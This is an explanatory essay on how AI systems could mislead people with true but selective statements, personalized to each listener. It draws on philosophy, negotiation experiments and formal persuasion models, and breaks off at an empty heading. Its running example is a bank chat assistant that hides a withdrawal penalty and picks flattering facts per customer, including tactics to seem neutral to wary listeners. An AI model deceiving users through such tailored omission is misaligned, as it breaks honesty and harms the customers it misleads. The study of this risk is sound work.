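# How listener modeling and personalization affect misleading but true statements from AI

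## What does it mean to mislead someone with true statements?

Listener modeling is predicting what a particular person knows, cares about and will conclude from a remark. People do it constantly, mostly without noticing. Chatbots do some of it too. They run on large language models, which are programs that learn how people use words from large amounts of text, and their replies change with what a user has written. Personalization is using such information to change the message that one person receives. Both can help the listener, as when a doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a nurse and to a child. They can also help a speaker who wants the listener to believe something untrue. The speaker can do this without stating a falsehood, by choosing which true facts to give, in what order and with how much emphasis. AI safety researchers want to know whether a system that predicts a person's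 inferences well can mislead that person more effectively in this way. The terms used to discuss this question come mostly from philosophy and negotiation research.

### Lies, implicatures and palters

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that they believe it. The statement does not have to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner under interrogation tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he thinks the comrade is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, so the statement is true, but under the traditional definition the prisoner has still lied. A speaker who believes everything they say has not lied under this definition, even if they intend to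 mislead.

That leaves room for Mary. She is dating John, and last night she had a date with her ex-boyfriend, Valentino. John asks whether she has seen Valentino this week, and she answers: "Valentino's been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks." He has been. John assumes that her answer bears on his question, reasons that people with mononucleosis stay at home, and concludes that she has not seen him. Mary never said so. Philosophers call the thing she conveyed an implicature: something a speaker gets across that is no part of what the words themselves mean. The philosopher H. P. Grice developed the standard theory of it. A smaller example, from an entry on implicature in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the sentence "Some athletes smoke", which normally conveys that not all of them do. A speaker can add "indeed, all do" without contradicting themselves, so the "not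 all" was never in the sentence. Someone who believes that all athletes smoke and stops after "some" is misleading the audience but not lying to it. (A minority of philosophers would call this lying too, and would say the same of Mary.)

Paltering is actively using true statements to create a false impression. *Paltering* (Schauer and Zeckhauser, 2009) divides a lie into an intent to deceive, words that are literally false, and a listener who ends up with a wrong picture of the world. A palter has the intent and the wrong picture but not the false words. In one of the paper's examples, Zeckhauser, who plays tournament bridge, could answer a question about his successes by saying that he reached the finals of a world pairs championship, leaving out that about 10% of the pairs reach the finals and that his other results are usually worse.

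The bridge player's remark is also a case of selective truth, which means stating facts that favour one conclusion and leaving out facts that count against it. Unlike paltering, selective truth doesn't require an intention to mislead, so the term also fits a speaker who never thought about the effect. Whether it misleads depends partly on the reader. As Schauer and Zeckhauser point out, readers of inflated letters of recommendation know the custom and allow for the exaggeration. A newcomer who takes the same letter at face value gets the wrong idea of the candidate.

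It is difficult to use intention as the test of whether software misleads. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, reviewed research on persuasion by language models and found no agreement on whether such models have beliefs or intentions. One way to avoid this dispute is to define misleading by its effect on the listener, as leaving them with a less accurate belief than the speaker could have given them, whether or not any statement was false. Under this definition, a machine can palter, or mislead with true statements, much as a salesman can. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, give the example of a model that described an investment fund as having historically "demonstrated strong returns" but left out its high risks.

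### How often people palter, and what they think of it

In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) studied paltering in negotiations through two pilot studies and six experiments. They first checked whether ordinary people can recognise it. A hundred online participants read definitions of paltering, outright lying and silently letting someone's mistake stand, then sorted nine examples into the three categories, getting 7.9 right on average.

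The researchers then surveyed 184 executives on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School. In some or most of their negotiations, 52% reported paltering, 21% reported lying outright, and 57% reported leaving a counterpart's mistake uncorrected. Nearly a third considered their own palters honest, but only 5% considered their lies honest. The only other answer to how often they did these things was "few" negotiations, so the survey cannot distinguish people who palter rarely from people who never do. It also measures only what executives will admit to.

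The 52% also calls for caution because Harvard Business School concluded after an 18-month investigation that Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors, had committed research misconduct, as Pesquisa FAPESP reported. She denies the allegations and has sued the university, according to Particle.news' *Harvard Revokes Francesca Gino's Tenure Over Data Manipulation Allegations*. The Harvard Crimson (2023) reported that six of her co-authors were starting to publish information about the data behind all her papers. In the entry for the paltering paper, Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of her four co-authors say she helped to collect data only for the survey of executives, not for the experiments, and the fourth does not know. Rogers has posted the survey's raw data.

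In one experiment, 550 online participants imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer emailed to ask whether the car had ever had problems. One group chose between admitting the truth and flatly denying any problems. The other group chose between admitting the truth and a palter, a true but misleading statement: the car drives very smoothly, and last week it started with no trouble at −5 degrees Fahrenheit. The researchers set the chance of a sale, which earned a one-dollar bonus, at 30% for the truth, 60% for the palter and 80% for the lie. Even so, 71% of those who could palter did, compared with 55% of those who could lie. People seem to have given up some expected money to avoid saying something false.

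One experiment tested paltering face to face. Eighty students each played the owner of a piece of land, worth at most $44 million as an ordinary housing development and more than $60 million as a commercial one. The buyer, played by a member of the research team, always planned to build commercially. When the student asked about the buyer's plans, the buyer either admitted this, claimed to be building homes, or paltered by replying, "We have only ever developed residential property before." Students then wrote down the lowest price they would accept, knowing that a higher sale price meant a bigger bonus. Afterwards they opened an envelope that revealed the buyer's real plan.

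| What the buyer did | Sellers who expected commercial use | Average lowest price sellers would accept | Buyer's honesty after the reveal (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 5.99 |
| Paltered | 8% | $46.5 million | 2.98 |
| Lied | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.32 |

On every measure in the table, the results for the palter are close to those for the lie, and none of the differences is statistically significant. With 80 students in three groups, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Before they opened the envelope, sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally.

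Speakers and listeners judge the same palter differently. In another car-sale scenario, people who imagined sending the palter rated their own ethics 3.42 out of 7, while people who imagined buying the car rated the seller's 2.49. Rogers and colleagues suggest that palterers focus on the truth of their words and do not foresee how angry the other side will be. A later experiment, in which 98 pairs bargained over the land in an online chat, offers only limited support for this explanation. Buyers told to palter rated their own honesty 5.0 out of 7, and the sellers, after learning of the coming change in the land's value, rated it 2.8. But buyers told to be honest also rated themselves higher than their sellers did, 6.1 to 4.6. Paltering widened the gap by only about 0.7 of a point, which fell just short of the usual threshold for significance.

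In that chat experiment, buyers in the paltering group who reached a deal made 16% more profit than buyers in the honest group who did. But the paltering group failed to reach a deal 15% of the time, compared with 2% in the honest group, so the two groups earned almost exactly the same over all pairs.

### Listener models and the claim in three links

In the face-to-face experiment, all the students in the paltering group heard much the same generic answer, which the researchers had prepared before meeting them. Rogers and colleagues suspected that the experiment therefore understates how well people palter in everyday life, when they can choose their timing and wording.

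To choose well what to say, a speaker needs a listener model, which is an explicit or implicit prediction of what a given person knows, values and will infer from a statement. In an old joke from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pavel tells Trofim on a train that he is going to Pinsk. Trofim calls him a liar for saying Pinsk to make him think Minsk, when Trofim knows that Pavel really is going to Pinsk. A trusting passenger would have learned the truth from Pavel's answer, while a slightly less shrewd Trofim would have concluded that Pavel was going to Minsk. Whether the same words inform or mislead depends on the listener's suspicions.

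A software system's model of the listener may be explicit, such as a stored note that a customer worries about fees. It may also be implicit, existing only as a tendency for the output to change with cues in what the user types. Jones and Bergen list writing style and demographic details among the cues that language models can respond to. They also report that language models have had partial and growing success on tests of reasoning about other people's mental states.

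Suppose a bank's chat assistant recommends a savings product to two customers. The product has a heavy penalty for withdrawing money within five years, and both customers will need their money in two, so it suits neither. The product does have low annual charges and above-average returns over the past five years, and the bank is large and long established. Customer A cares about charges, and customer B cares about past returns. The assistant says nothing false but does not mention the penalty.

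The claim that listener modeling makes this sort of thing worse is really three claims in a row.

1. **Prediction.** The system predicts what this particular listener will infer from a statement: that A, for instance, will take low charges as a sign that the product is right for them.
2. **Choice.** The system uses that prediction to choose among true statements, so that A hears about charges and B about returns.
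3. **Result.** The listener ends up with a less accurate belief than a generic message would have left, the generic message being the single one that works best on average, sent unchanged to everyone.

The chain can break at any point. An assistant might register A's interest in charges and still give everybody the same facts. It might tailor its facts but fail to mislead A, because A has read the small print. And if the generic message already convinces both customers that the product suits them, both are misled and personalization has added nothing. Schauer and Zeckhauser remark that there may be only one way to lie about something but many ways to palter about it. Their remark is not a measurement, but it is a reason to expect that knowledge of the listener would help, because the more true statements there are to choose from, the more there is to gain from picking the right one.

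### Why a persuasion score does not measure deception

Experiments on the last link have a measurement problem because they usually measure persuasion, which includes more than deception. Researchers ask people how far they agree with a claim, show them a message, and ask again, and the change is the persuasion score. Jones and Bergen define persuasion as influence that works through a person's own reasoning or decision-making and that the person could in principle resist. It includes rational persuasion, which uses open argument and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. Deception is manipulation that induces false beliefs. Jones and Bergen add that the boundary between rational persuasion and manipulation may not be sharp, and give the selective use of facts as an example.

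A persuasion score doesn't measure whether people were misled. A message that moves someone 20 points towards agreeing with a claim gets the same score whether the claim is true or false. The person ends up better informed if the claim is true, but worse informed if it is false. Jones and Bergen describe work in which conversations with a language model weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, partly because the model had information about obscure versions of a theory that a human opponent would not have come across. A model that did this better by tailoring its arguments to each believer would get a higher persuasion score without misleading anyone.

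The score can also miss deception altogether. Suppose customer A is already convinced that the savings product is a good fit, and the assistant replies with the true fact about low charges. A's opinion does not move, so the persuasion score is zero, even though A would have dropped the idea if the assistant had mentioned the penalty.

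## Why would knowing the listener make true statements more misleading?

The bank's assistant told customer A about charges and customer B about past returns, and mentioned the penalty to neither. The standard way for cognitive scientists to model such a choice is the Rational Speech Act model, in which a speaker picks words by predicting how a listener will interpret them, and a listener interprets words by considering why a speaker would have picked them. The basic model assumes the speaker wants to inform, but adding one term lets it also describe a speaker who has something to sell.

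### From the literal listener to the motivated speaker

Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, start from a literal listener, L₀, who takes every statement at face value. Before hearing anything, this listener gives each possible state of the world w some probability P(w). On hearing a statement u, the listener rules out every state in which u is false and keeps the rest in their old proportions:

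L₀(w | u) ∝ P(w) if u is true in w, and 0 if it is not

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the listener rescales the results until they add up to 1. Next comes a speaker who knows the true state and wants the listener to believe in it:

S(u | w) ∝ exp[α · ln L₀(w | u)]

The number α sets how reliably the speaker picks the best statement. At α = 0 the speaker picks at random, and as α grows the speaker settles on the single statement that makes the truth most probable to the literal listener. (The full version also subtracts a cost for long or awkward statements.) Last comes a pragmatic listener, who works backwards from what the speaker chose:

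L₁(w | u) ∝ P(w) · S(u | w)

Suppose a speaker must use one word to pick out a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. A literal listener who hears "blue" gives each of the two blue objects a 50% chance. But "circle" fits only the blue circle, so with α = 1, a speaker who means the circle says "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third. No word fits only the blue square, so a speaker who means it says "blue" or "square" equally often. A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" therefore gives the blue square a 60% chance and the blue circle 40%, and this shift from 50% is an implicature.

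Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, add the sales motive. Their speaker has a goal state g, which the speaker wants the listener to believe in whether or not it is the true one, and gives each statement the score

U(u) = ln L₀(w | u) + β · ln L₀(g | u)

The first, epistemic term is higher the more the listener believes the truth. The second, persuasive term is higher the more the listener believes g. The weight β sets how much persuasion counts, and the speaker picks each statement with probability proportional to exp(α · U). When β = 0, the model reduces to the informative speaker.

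A false statement leaves the literal listener with no belief in the true state. The epistemic term is then the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity, so no persuasive gain can make up for it. Barnett and colleagues also allow a tiny number in place of the zero, in which case a large enough β would make lying worthwhile. A true but misleading statement lowers the epistemic term only a little or not at all, so a modest β can be enough to make it worthwhile.

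Barnett and colleagues built a game, the Stick Contest, in which this is easy to see. Five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, lie out of a judge's sight. The judge has to decide whether their average length is above or below 5 inches. Two contestants can see the sticks. One earns a reward if the judge decides on "longer", the other if the judge decides on "shorter", and each may show the judge one stick. Take the sticks 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9. Their average is 6, so "longer" is right, but the contestant who wants "shorter" can show the 2-inch stick. If all whole-inch lengths are equally likely, a judge who takes that stick at face value goes from 47% sure of "shorter" to 68%. (The starting figure is below 50% because the average can also be exactly 5.)

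In this game every true statement gives the judge the length of exactly one stick. The epistemic term is then the same for all of them and drops out, which leaves

S(u | w, g) ∝ exp[α · β · ln L₀(g | u)]

When the rules force this speaker to tell the truth, it chooses among true statements only by how persuasive they are. Outside such games, some true statements are more informative than others, and a speaker with a small β will often still choose the more informative one.

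Everything the speaker needs to know about the listener is in L₀, and so in the listener's prior beliefs P(w). Suppose customer A believes that 60% of the products that would suit A have low charges, and only 20% of those that wouldn't. Customer B thinks charges have nothing to do with whether a product suits B. Truthfully saying that a product has low charges makes A more confident that it is suitable but doesn't change B's view. A fact's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the listener thinks the fact would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Here it is 60/20 = 3 for A and 1 for B. For this choice, a listener model is a good guess at these ratios.

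### The inequality

Write b_i(u) for how strongly listener i believes the speaker's claim after hearing statement u, and let the speaker choose u from a fixed set of true statements. The generic message, u°, is the statement with the highest average belief over all listeners. Now let the speaker choose separately for each listener. For listener i, the best choice can't do worse than u°, because u° is still among the options:

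max over u of b_i(u) ≥ b_i(u°)

That holds for every listener, so it holds for the average:

average over i of [max over u of b_i(u)] ≥ max over u of [average over i of b_i(u)]

The left side is the average belief when each listener gets the statement that works best on them, and the right side is the average belief when they all get u°, the single statement that works best overall. The two sides are equal only if u° is a best statement for every listener, in which case the speaker gains nothing by telling listeners apart.

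The proof is short because it assumes that the speaker knows b_i exactly and that b_i stays the same when listeners learn that the speaker is choosing statements for each of them. It also doesn't show how large the gain is, and the gain may be tiny. The same proof covers an honest speaker who tailors statements to inform, if b_i is replaced with the accuracy of the listener's belief. The same reasoning applies to a campaign that sends different true messages to different voters.

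### Two customers and three facts

The bank's two customers, A and B, both start out 50% sure that the savings product suits them. The assistant has room for one fact. Fact 1, the low charges, has a likelihood ratio of 3 for A and 1 for B. Fact 2, the good past returns, has a ratio of 1 for A and 3 for B. Fact 3, that the bank is large and long established, has a ratio of 2 for both. A customer updates by multiplying the odds by the ratio, so odds of 1 to 1 become 3 to 1 (75%) after a fact with ratio 3, and 2 to 1 (67%) after a fact with ratio 2.

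| What the assistant mentions | A's belief | B's belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges, to both | 75% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Past returns, to both | 50% | 75% | 62.5% |
| Size and age of the bank, to both | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Charges to A, past returns to B | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The best generic message is the one about the bank, although it isn't the most persuasive message for either customer. Tailoring raises their confidence that the product suits them by about 8 more points. The product suits neither customer, so this increase takes them further from the truth. Telling them about the penalty would have brought them closer to it. If a customer thinks a heavy penalty is 30 times likelier on an unsuitable product than on a suitable one, then A, after hearing about both the charges and the penalty, ends up about 9% confident that the product is suitable.

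The 75% figure holds only if the assistant knows which customer is which. Suppose it identifies the customer correctly with probability q and otherwise gives the wrong fact, which leaves the customer's belief at 50%. The average belief is then 75% × q + 50% × (1 − q), or 50% plus 25q points. This is higher than the average with the generic fact only when q is above two thirds. An assistant that guessed by tossing a coin would produce an average belief of 62.5%, which is lower than with the generic fact.

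The two-thirds threshold applies to a system that always tailors. A system that can estimate its own confidence can do better by using the generic fact whenever its confidence is low. Suppose it identifies a quarter of customers with certainty and has a 50% chance of being right about each of the rest. Its overall q is 62.5%, and if it tailored to everyone it would reach about 66%, just short of the generic message. If it tailors only to the quarter it identifies with certainty and tells everyone else about the bank, it reaches about 69%. So a system with a fairly weak listener model can still do better than the generic message alone, provided it doesn't overestimate the model's accuracy.

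The gain from tailoring also depends on what other facts are available. If the bank's size and age had a ratio of 3 for both customers, mentioning them would bring both customers to 75%, and the assistant could ignore the difference between them. Without that fact, the best generic message would reach only 62.5%, and any system better than a coin toss would beat it. Tailoring helps most when each good fact works on only a few people, and little when a single fact works on everybody.

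The limit of one fact at a time also matters. If the assistant could give both customers all three facts, and they treated the facts as independent, both would reach odds of 6 to 1, or 86%, without any listener model. A long conversation loosens this limit, but it gives the system a new choice of what to say at every turn.

Finally, a stronger belief doesn't always change what a customer does. If A and B each open an account once they are 70% sure, neither opens one after the generic message, but both do after the tailored ones. If they each need to be only 60% sure, both already open one after the generic message.

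### The listener who asks why

The calculation leaves out the pragmatic listener. In it, A hears about low charges and updates without considering why the assistant mentioned them. A real customer might ask why a bank's assistant brought up charges and nothing else. Economists worked out the extreme version of this objection in the early 1980s. As Titova and Zhang (2025) recount in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that a seller who can prove a product's quality ends up revealing it, however bad it is. This result is called unraveling.

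Suppose products come in five equally common grades, 1 to 5, and a seller can either prove the grade or say nothing. If buyers assume a silent seller has an average product, grade 3, then sellers of grades 4 and 5 gain by proving theirs. The silent sellers then have only grades 1 to 3, which average 2, so sellers of grade 3 prove theirs too. That leaves grades 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so sellers of grade 2 do the same. Only sellers of grade 1 still have any reason to keep quiet. The others disclose voluntarily because buyers read silence as bad news, so sellers can no longer mislead buyers by withholding the grade.

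Weak evidence can count as bad news in the same way. Barnett and colleagues give the example of a prosecutor whose whole case is one witness with circumstantial evidence. A juror who expects prosecutors to bring the best they have may conclude that there is nothing better, and come away thinking the defendant more likely to be innocent than before. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. In the model it falls out of the pragmatic listener's rule, once the listener puts the motivated speaker into it:

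L₁(w | u, g, β) ∝ P(w) · S(u | w, g, β)

In the Stick Contest, suppose the contestant who wants "longer" shows a 6-inch stick. A judge who takes it at face value becomes slightly more confident in "longer", going from 47% to 54%, because the stick is longer than 5 inches. A judge who is certain that the contestant has shown the longest of the five sticks infers that none of the other four is longer than 6 inches. That judge's belief in "longer" drops to about 3%, still assuming that all lengths are equally likely.

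People react less drastically, as Barnett and colleagues found in an online study. They recruited 804 people, 723 of whom finished the task and passed attention checks. Each participant first picked which of the sticks 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 each contestant would be most likely to show. Then the participant played the judge and gave a verdict on a slider, where 50 was neutral. About two thirds, 485 people, had expected contestants to show their strongest stick. After seeing weak evidence (a 6-inch stick from the contestant who wanted "longer", or a 4-inch stick from the one who wanted "shorter"), they gave an average verdict of 34.7, which went against the contestant who showed it. The other 238, who had expected a weaker stick, averaged 50.1, so on average the weak evidence did not sway them.

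The split fits the theory, but the researchers didn't assign anyone to be suspicious. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people who expect the strongest stick may differ in other ways too, such as how much thought they give the task. Their comparison of models is also close. On a measure where lower is better, the version of their model that used each person's stated expectations scored −16.4. The best rival, in which people mark down any evidence below some minimum strength, scored −13.3. Both scores had standard errors of about 9.

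The same reasoning can undo the effect of the tailored fact in the savings example. Suppose A knows that the assistant is there to sell. A thinks the assistant would mention the absence of a penalty five times in six, but would never mention a penalty if there were one. For A, silence about penalties then has a likelihood ratio of 1/6. Multiplying this by the likelihood ratio of 3 for low charges gives odds of 1 to 2, so the assistant's pitch lowers A's estimate from 50% to 33%.

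### When the seller is known to tailor

*Persuasion Through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2022) models a seller who can show a customer only one of a product's two attributes. A seller who knows nothing about the customer may show either one. A seller who has collected data on the customer shows the one that this customer values more. An unwary customer assumes that the other attribute is about average. A wary customer, who knows that the seller has studied them, infers that the other attribute is worth less to them than the one shown and lowers their estimate of its value.

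Let each attribute be worth anything from 0 to 1 to the customer, all values being equally likely, so that a product is worth 1 on average. A customer who sees an attribute worth 0.8 puts the whole product at 1.3 if unwary and at 1.2 if wary. Across all products, unwary customers of a tailoring seller overestimate the total by about 0.17, and wary ones get it right on average. What this does for the seller depends on how good the customer's alternative is. The chance that the customer accepts comes straight from the formulas in the paper:

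| Value of the customer's alternative | No data, either attribute shown | Better attribute shown, customer unwary | Better attribute shown, customer wary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 75% | 56% |
| 0.6 | 90% | 99% | 84% |

Tailoring always raises the chance of a sale to an unwary customer. With a wary customer, it raises the chance a little when the alternative is good and lowers it when the alternative is poor. In the second row, the seller would prefer to promise not to collect data. But the customer can't see whether the seller has kept the promise, and if customers believe it, the seller can raise the chance of a sale to 99% by breaking it. So the seller collects the data, the customer expects this, and the chance of a sale is only 84%.

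A second result from the model is a reason to worry less. Wary customers are usually better off with a seller who tailors, because they hear about the attribute that matters to them and can correct for the rest. Unwary customers don't necessarily lose either. If all values are equally likely, the losses from their extra mistaken purchases exactly cancel the gains from their extra good ones. If middling values are the most common, they gain when their alternative is at least as good as the average product and lose when it is worse. So a listener can end up with an inflated opinion and still decide no worse than they would have without tailoring. But this depends on the attributes being matters of taste, which one customer values and another doesn't. The withdrawal penalty is bad for both A and B, and an assistant that tailors its facts has no more reason to mention it than one that doesn't.

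### What the suspicious listener has to know

Suspicion can therefore protect people, but the proofs assume the listener knows a great deal. The buyer in the unraveling story knows that the seller wants a higher price, that the seller knows the grade, and that the seller could have proved it. If the buyer doesn't know one of these things, silence is harder to interpret. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a buyer who isn't sure whether the seller knows the quality, and finds that unraveling stops, since silence may then mean ignorance. Similarly, a letter that praises only a student's handwriting is damning from a tutor, but not from someone who has seen nothing else of the student's work. Titova and Zhang add that the buyer's options matter too. If the buyer can only buy or not buy, sellers of good products may stay silent along with sellers of bad ones, as long as the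 buyer still buys. A customer deciding whether to open an account faces this kind of yes-or-no choice.

The listener also needs to know how many facts the speaker had to choose from. Suppose any one fact about a good product is favourable with probability 70%, and about a bad product with probability 30%. Someone who sees one favourable fact and thinks it was the only one goes from 50% to 70% confidence that the product is good. But if the seller had ten facts and picked a favourable one, the listener should go only to about 51%, because 97% of bad products have at least one favourable fact. A listener who has no idea whether the seller had one fact or ten has no right correction to make. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) finds that such a seller does best by claiming a somewhat inflated quality and presenting real data that look just like data from a product of that quality.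 The paper concludes that having more data helps the seller whether or not the data are informative. A language model trained on most of what people have written about savings products has a very large pool of facts, and the customer can't tell how large.

In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment under conditions that favored the listener. Senders saw the true state and a number of noisy signals about it, and could pass on some of them but not invent any. The researchers varied how many signals senders could disclose (one or three) and how many they had to choose from (just that number, 10 or 50), and told receivers both numbers. Receivers discounted more when senders had a larger pool, as the theory predicts, but not enough, and their guesses were too high in every version. They made errors of about the same size over signals that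 senders had hidden and signals that senders had cherry-picked. Cherry-picking caused more error overall only because senders did much more of it. Most senders stayed close to the self-interested strategy, but a minority held back their best signals when the true state was low, apparently because they disliked deceiving people.

Other laboratory experiments had similar results. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that many receivers were not skeptical enough about what senders had left out unless they got repeated feedback. A customer whose savings are locked up for five years gets feedback only once, and late. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment in which senders had either one or two attributes to disclose. Senders with two disclosed more bad news because they expected receivers to grow suspicious of whichever attribute they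 withheld, but receivers did not become more suspicious. All of these experiments are games with numbers and small stakes, in which players know that the other side is playing against them. People chatting with an assistant may be more wary than these players, or much less.

An older method is easier for the reader. The historian Baruch Halpern reads the boasts of Assyrian kings by looking for the least impressive deed that could lie behind each one, so a claimed conquest of Egypt may have been only a raid on a border post in the Sinai. He calls this the Tiglath-Pileser principle, after one of the kings. A customer could likewise read "above-average returns over the past five years" as barely above average, over the one period that looked good. Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues (2026), in *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion*, turn the principle into a formal system and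 suggest that overseers could use it on AI systems. The method requires speakers to base their claims on facts, which a truth constraint ensures. It also requires the reader to know which way the speaker slants things, and Conradie and colleagues stress that speakers may hide this or mislead the audience about it.

A speaker with a good listener model can also predict the listener's suspicion. In the inequality, b_i(u) is what listener i will actually believe, doubts included, so a speaker who sees that A reads silence as bad news will choose a different statement for A than for trusting B. Barnett and colleagues describe how, when listeners are unsure of a speaker's agenda, the speaker may do better to avoid the strongest argument and seem neutral. Some of the participants who expected milder sticks may have been thinking this way. With customer A, the assistant might mention the low charges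 along with a small but real drawback, such as a clumsy website, and still leave out the penalty.

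## How do order and emphasis mislead some listeners and not others?

Suppose the bank's assistant now has to tell every customer everything, including the penalty for early withdrawal. It can still decide what to mention first and how to word each fact.

The order of the facts makes no difference to an ideal reasoner. Customer A, told about both the low charges and the penalty, ends up about 9% sure that the savings product is suitable whichever comes first, because multiplying the odds by two ratios gives the same result in either order. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) calls this informational path independence, meaning that someone who applies Bayes' rule to a single starting belief reaches a belief that depends only on the total information. So if order misleads people, they are either departing from Bayes' rule or reading something into the order itself.

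A customer who assumes the assistant leads with what matters most will give the opening fact extra weight, but one who assumes it is trying to sell something may take a weak opening fact as a sign that nothing better follows, at least until they see the rest. Some players in the Stick Contest planned around how their choices would be interpreted. When Barnett and colleagues asked contestants how they had chosen sticks, one said they wanted to avoid the extremes at first so that they would seem to have picked an average stick, and another said they wanted to show some variation to gain trust.

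### The belief-adjustment model

The best-known account of how people depart from the ideal is the belief-adjustment model, which the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn set out in 1992. A person holds a belief C between 0 and 1 and adjusts it after each fact:

Cₖ = Cₖ₋₁ + wₖ · (sₖ − R)

Here sₖ is the strength of the k-th fact, from −1 to 1, and R is the reference point the person compares it with, which is 0 when the person is judging whether a claim is true. The weight wₖ depends on the direction of the fact:

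wₖ = p · (1 − Cₖ₋₁) if the fact is favourable

wₖ = n · Cₖ₋₁ if the fact is unfavourable

The numbers p and n, between 0 and 1, are the person's sensitivity to favourable and unfavourable facts. Barnett and colleagues restate the model without them, which amounts to setting both to 1. Take a customer with those settings who starts at 0.5 and hears one fact of strength +0.6 and one of −0.6:

| Order | Start | After one fact | After both |
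|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable fact first | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Favourable fact last | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

A Bayesian who thought the facts equally strong would finish at 0.5 in either order. In the model, an unfavourable fact removes a share of the listener's current belief, so it lowers a confident person's belief more than a doubtful person's. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) explain in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* that this contrast produces strong recency effects (the last item wins) when the evidence is mixed, and no order effects when it all points the same way.

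If the favourable fact has strength s and the unfavourable one has strength −t, putting the favourable fact last instead of first raises the final belief by (p · s) × (n · t), whatever the starting belief. In the table, the increase is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. For a customer half as sensitive to both facts, it is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

Hogarth and Einhorn predicted recency, where the latest item has the most influence, when people revise their opinion after each item or have to work through complicated material piece by piece. They predicted primacy, where the first item has the most influence, when people judge a short list of simple items only once, at the end, because people then anchor on the first item and adjust too little for the rest. They also expected primacy in very long series, where people grow less responsive as they go on. So a customer might be swayed by the opening of a short answer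 read in one go, but by the latest reply if the assistant spread the same facts over several turns.

Experiments mostly support the recency prediction. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency when the evidence was inconsistent, and a larger effect when the items differed more in strength. Training participants did not remove it. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), participants learned from repeated trials with feedback how a plane's route and identification related to whether it was hostile or commercial, and order still affected their judgments. In the Stick Contest, judges also gave more weight to the second contestant's stick than to the first's, even when the two were equally far from the midpoint.

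But the model does badly with suspicious listeners. With R at 0, any favourable fact must raise belief, so it can't explain why a 6-inch stick lowered people's confidence in "longer". This basic version scored 57.7, with a standard error of about 10, on a measure where lower is better and Barnett and colleagues' best model scored −16.4.

If every customer updates step by step, the favourable fact should come last for all of them, and a listener model doesn't help choose the order. But the best order could differ between customers, because some respond to the opening and others to the ending. If half the customers behave as in the table and the other half behave the opposite way, any fixed order gives an average belief of 0.5, while the best order for each customer gives 0.68. Choosing the order from a guess about each customer's type also beats a fixed order, even if the guess is only slightly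 better than chance. The best order also differs if customers disagree about which facts are favourable. One may like that the account is online only, and another may be put off by it.

Other models help identify which customers might show primacy, giving more weight to what they hear first. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* describes people who are unsure of their starting belief and consider several at once. They discard some after the opening fact and carry the rest forward, so the opening counts for more. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (2014) predicts that most listeners give more weight to what they hear last, and that only those who react against what they hear show primacy. These are mathematical predictions, and an assistant would look for different traits in a customer depending on which model it used.

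### Order in AI summaries

In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 American participants imagined buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. They read each product's description, then an AI summary of its reviews and a few of the reviews themselves, in either order. After each step they rated on five-point scales how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it. The researchers made positive and negative versions of each summary by reversing its judgments, so both covered the same features.

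The AI summary shifted participants' feelings about the product toward the summary's sentiment by about 0.9 of a point when it came before the reviews, and by about 0.4 when it came after them. The reviews had much the same influence in either position. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more, so asking them what had influenced them would not have revealed the effect.

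The smaller effect of a summary read last doesn't fit the belief-adjustment model neatly, because participants gave a rating after every step, which should favour whatever came last. Summaries were powerful when they came early, so assuming that people found them weaker than reviews doesn't explain the result. The five-point scale may account for some of the difference. Where the reviews and the summary agreed, the reviews had already moved people's ratings, which left little room for a further shift. Even when the summary contradicted the reviews, 46% of participants' ratings of their feelings stayed the same after they read it.

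The order in which a language model reads its sources can also affect what the user sees. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found that when models summarize several news articles, their summaries are closest in meaning to the article they read first. If an assistant retrieved one user's favourite newspaper first and another user's last, the two could get differently slanted summaries of the same articles, even if no one intended it. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) assumes that any systematic highlighting of one part of a text may influence readers.

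### Gains, losses and percentages

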